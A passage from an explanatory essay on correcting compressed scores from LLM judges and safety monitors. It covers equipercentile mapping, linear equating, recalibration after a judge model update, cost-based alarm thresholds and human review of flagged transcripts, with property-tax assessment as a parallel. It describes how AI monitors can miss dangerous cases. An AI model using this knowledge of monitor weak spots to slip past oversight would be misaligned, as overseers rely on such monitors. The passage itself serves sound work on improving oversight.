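| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 0.52 |

Most of the gain came from removing the offset, and ten human-scored essays were enough to bring the typical error down to 167. The difference between the offset correction and linear equating was too small to be sure of.

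Equipercentile mapping replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile, so an essay that the judge ranks above 90% of the others gets the score that 90% of the human scores fall below. Sunkavalli attributes the mapping's larger error to overfitting, but the mapping would probably have done badly even with unlimited data because it gives the judge's scores the same standard deviation as the human scores, 180. Two sets of scores with that standard deviation and a correlation of 0.52 typically differ by 180 × √(2 × 0.48), or about 176 points.

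Linear equating normally matches the average and the spread too, so its error should also have been about 176. The reported 154 is what we would expect from the straight line that best predicts the human scores (180 × √(1 − 0.52²) = 154), so Sunkavalli seems to have fitted a line of that kind. It would multiply each score's distance from the average by about 0.68, which would bring the scores of weak and strong essays closer together. The correction with the smallest average error was probably the one that compressed the scores most.

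A school that wants to reduce compression therefore shouldn't choose a correction by its average error. Giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180, which is lower than the uncorrected judges' error and about the same as that of equipercentile mapping, but students would learn nothing from their scores.

The same problem affects a more elaborate method. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) turned each judge's written explanation into a list of numbers and combined these with the judge's score to predict the human score. On summaries rated from 1 to 7, this cut the average squared error of one judge, Prometheus, from 6.35 to 2.63. But the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.317 to 0.323, and the rank correlation fell slightly. For a least-squares predictor, the slope of predicted scores against human scores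 is about the square of their correlation, here 0.323², or 0.10. So if people rate one summary a point higher than another, the corrected judge rates it only about a tenth of a point higher on average. Noise in the human ratings explains part of this very strong compression.

The method can also add information, because an explanation may mention problems that the score doesn't reflect. Sahoo and colleagues raised Prometheus's correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.30 on ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were. This could help when a monitor describes a serious violation correctly but gives it a 2.

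Corrections also stop working when the judge changes, as it did between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the harsher 4.6. Sunkavalli found that recalibrating each version on 100 essays removed the 133-point gap on average, leaving an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. Rescoring the same 20 essays after an update detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

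### Changing the decision instead of the score

An operator can leave a calibrated score alone and set the alarm level according to how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a dangerous case is k times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + k). In the danger example, an alarm at 70 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad, one at 64 if a miss is about four times as bad, and one at 60 if a miss is about twelve times as bad. The operator has to state this ratio openly, whereas stretching the scores sets it without anyone choosing it.

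The operator can also use the lower alarm only to choose cases for human review. Of 1,000 cases, about 79 score above 60, and 15 of these are truly above 70. Careful reviewers could pick out those 15 and dismiss the other 64. Their review adds information where it is most useful, but they would never see the other eight dangerous cases, which scored below 60. Checking a random sample of 100 low-scoring cases would find, on average, fewer than one of those eight.

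Sending people only the cases where the judge reports low confidence is riskier, as the confident mistakes in the psychiatric triage study showed.

### Using all of a judge's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it gives one, and most developers keep only the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with averaging all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average was better at choosing the answer people preferred.

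One reason is that the average breaks ties. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, the preferred and rejected answers had the same most likely score in 17% of pairs. Comparing the averages identified the preferred answer in 72% of these ties. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made its probabilities much more concentrated and often made its choices worse. The study's four judges are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

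Wang and colleagues measured how well judges choose between answers, not whether their scores are compressed. Averaging a judge's possible scores could make compression worse at the ends of the scale. If a judge gives a 70% probability to a 9 and 30% to a 7, the average is 8.4, and it would reach 9 only if the judge gave the 9 a probability of 100%.

For an alarm, the probability of a high score is more useful than the average score. Suppose a judge gives a transcript a 60% chance of being a 4 for danger, a 25% chance of being a 5 and a 15% chance of being a 9. The most likely score is 4 and the average is 5, so an alarm set at 8 wouldn't go off using either one. But an alarm set to go off whenever the chance of an 8 or more is above 10% would. Wang and colleagues tried a similar idea for answer quality, lowering an answer's score when the judge saw some chance that it was bad. This raised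 accuracy by about half a percentage point on one benchmark.

This rule depends on accurate probabilities. The operator should check that about 15% of the cases given a 15% chance of being severe turn out to be severe, since a judge's ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

### Which correction suits which use?

| Use of the score | Suitable correction |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sound an alarm | Keep the score calibrated, set the alarm level from the costs, and have people review the flagged cases |
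| Estimating how dangerous one case is | Keep the score calibrated and report the range of likely values |
| Setting an amount in proportion to value, such as a tax | Reduce compression partly, through training or rescaling, and check each price group |
| Comparing the averages of large groups | Stretch the scores until they are unbiased by true value |
| Ranking cases | Get better information, because uniform rescaling doesn't change the order |

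Property tax is the hardest of these cases to settle. Leaving the values compressed overcharges the owners of cheap homes as a group, but stretching them makes the errors on individual homes larger. A partial correction like the Surrogate is a reasonable compromise, since it halved the measured bias with a small loss of accuracy. For an alarm, stretching the scores has no advantage over moving the threshold, and the stretched scores are easy to misread.

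### Testing corrections at the extremes

Developers usually have the least data on the cases they most want to correct. A random sample of 100 cases from the danger example would contain about two above 70, and seven in eight such samples would contain none at 80 or above. The developer would have to estimate the correction mainly from ordinary cases and assume it also holds for extreme ones.

Even a small error in the slope can then greatly change the corrected scores of cases far from the mean. Suppose the sample shows only that the slope is between 0.4 and 0.6. A case that scored 52 would get a corrected score between 53 and 55, but a case that scored 65 would get one between 75 and 88.

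A correction can also fail in parts of the range. If a judge almost never scores above 7, it may give a 7 both to cases that deserve it and to cases that deserve a 10, and rescaling can't separate them. In Cook County, the cheapest thirtieth of homes by sale price still had a median ratio of about 1.5 under the Surrogate, even though the overall PRB was within its range. Noise in the sale prices accounts for some of that. At higher strengths, the Surrogate valued some lower- and middle-priced homes well below their sale prices, and the overall measures didn't show this either.

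A developer should therefore fit the correction on one set of cases and test it on another that includes many extreme ones, taken from known incidents or from transcripts with inserted failures. The test cases should also be newer than the fitting cases. Acevedo Villena and colleagues chose the Surrogate's strength so that errors on the log scale would rise by no more than 2%, but on later sales they rose by 3.1%.
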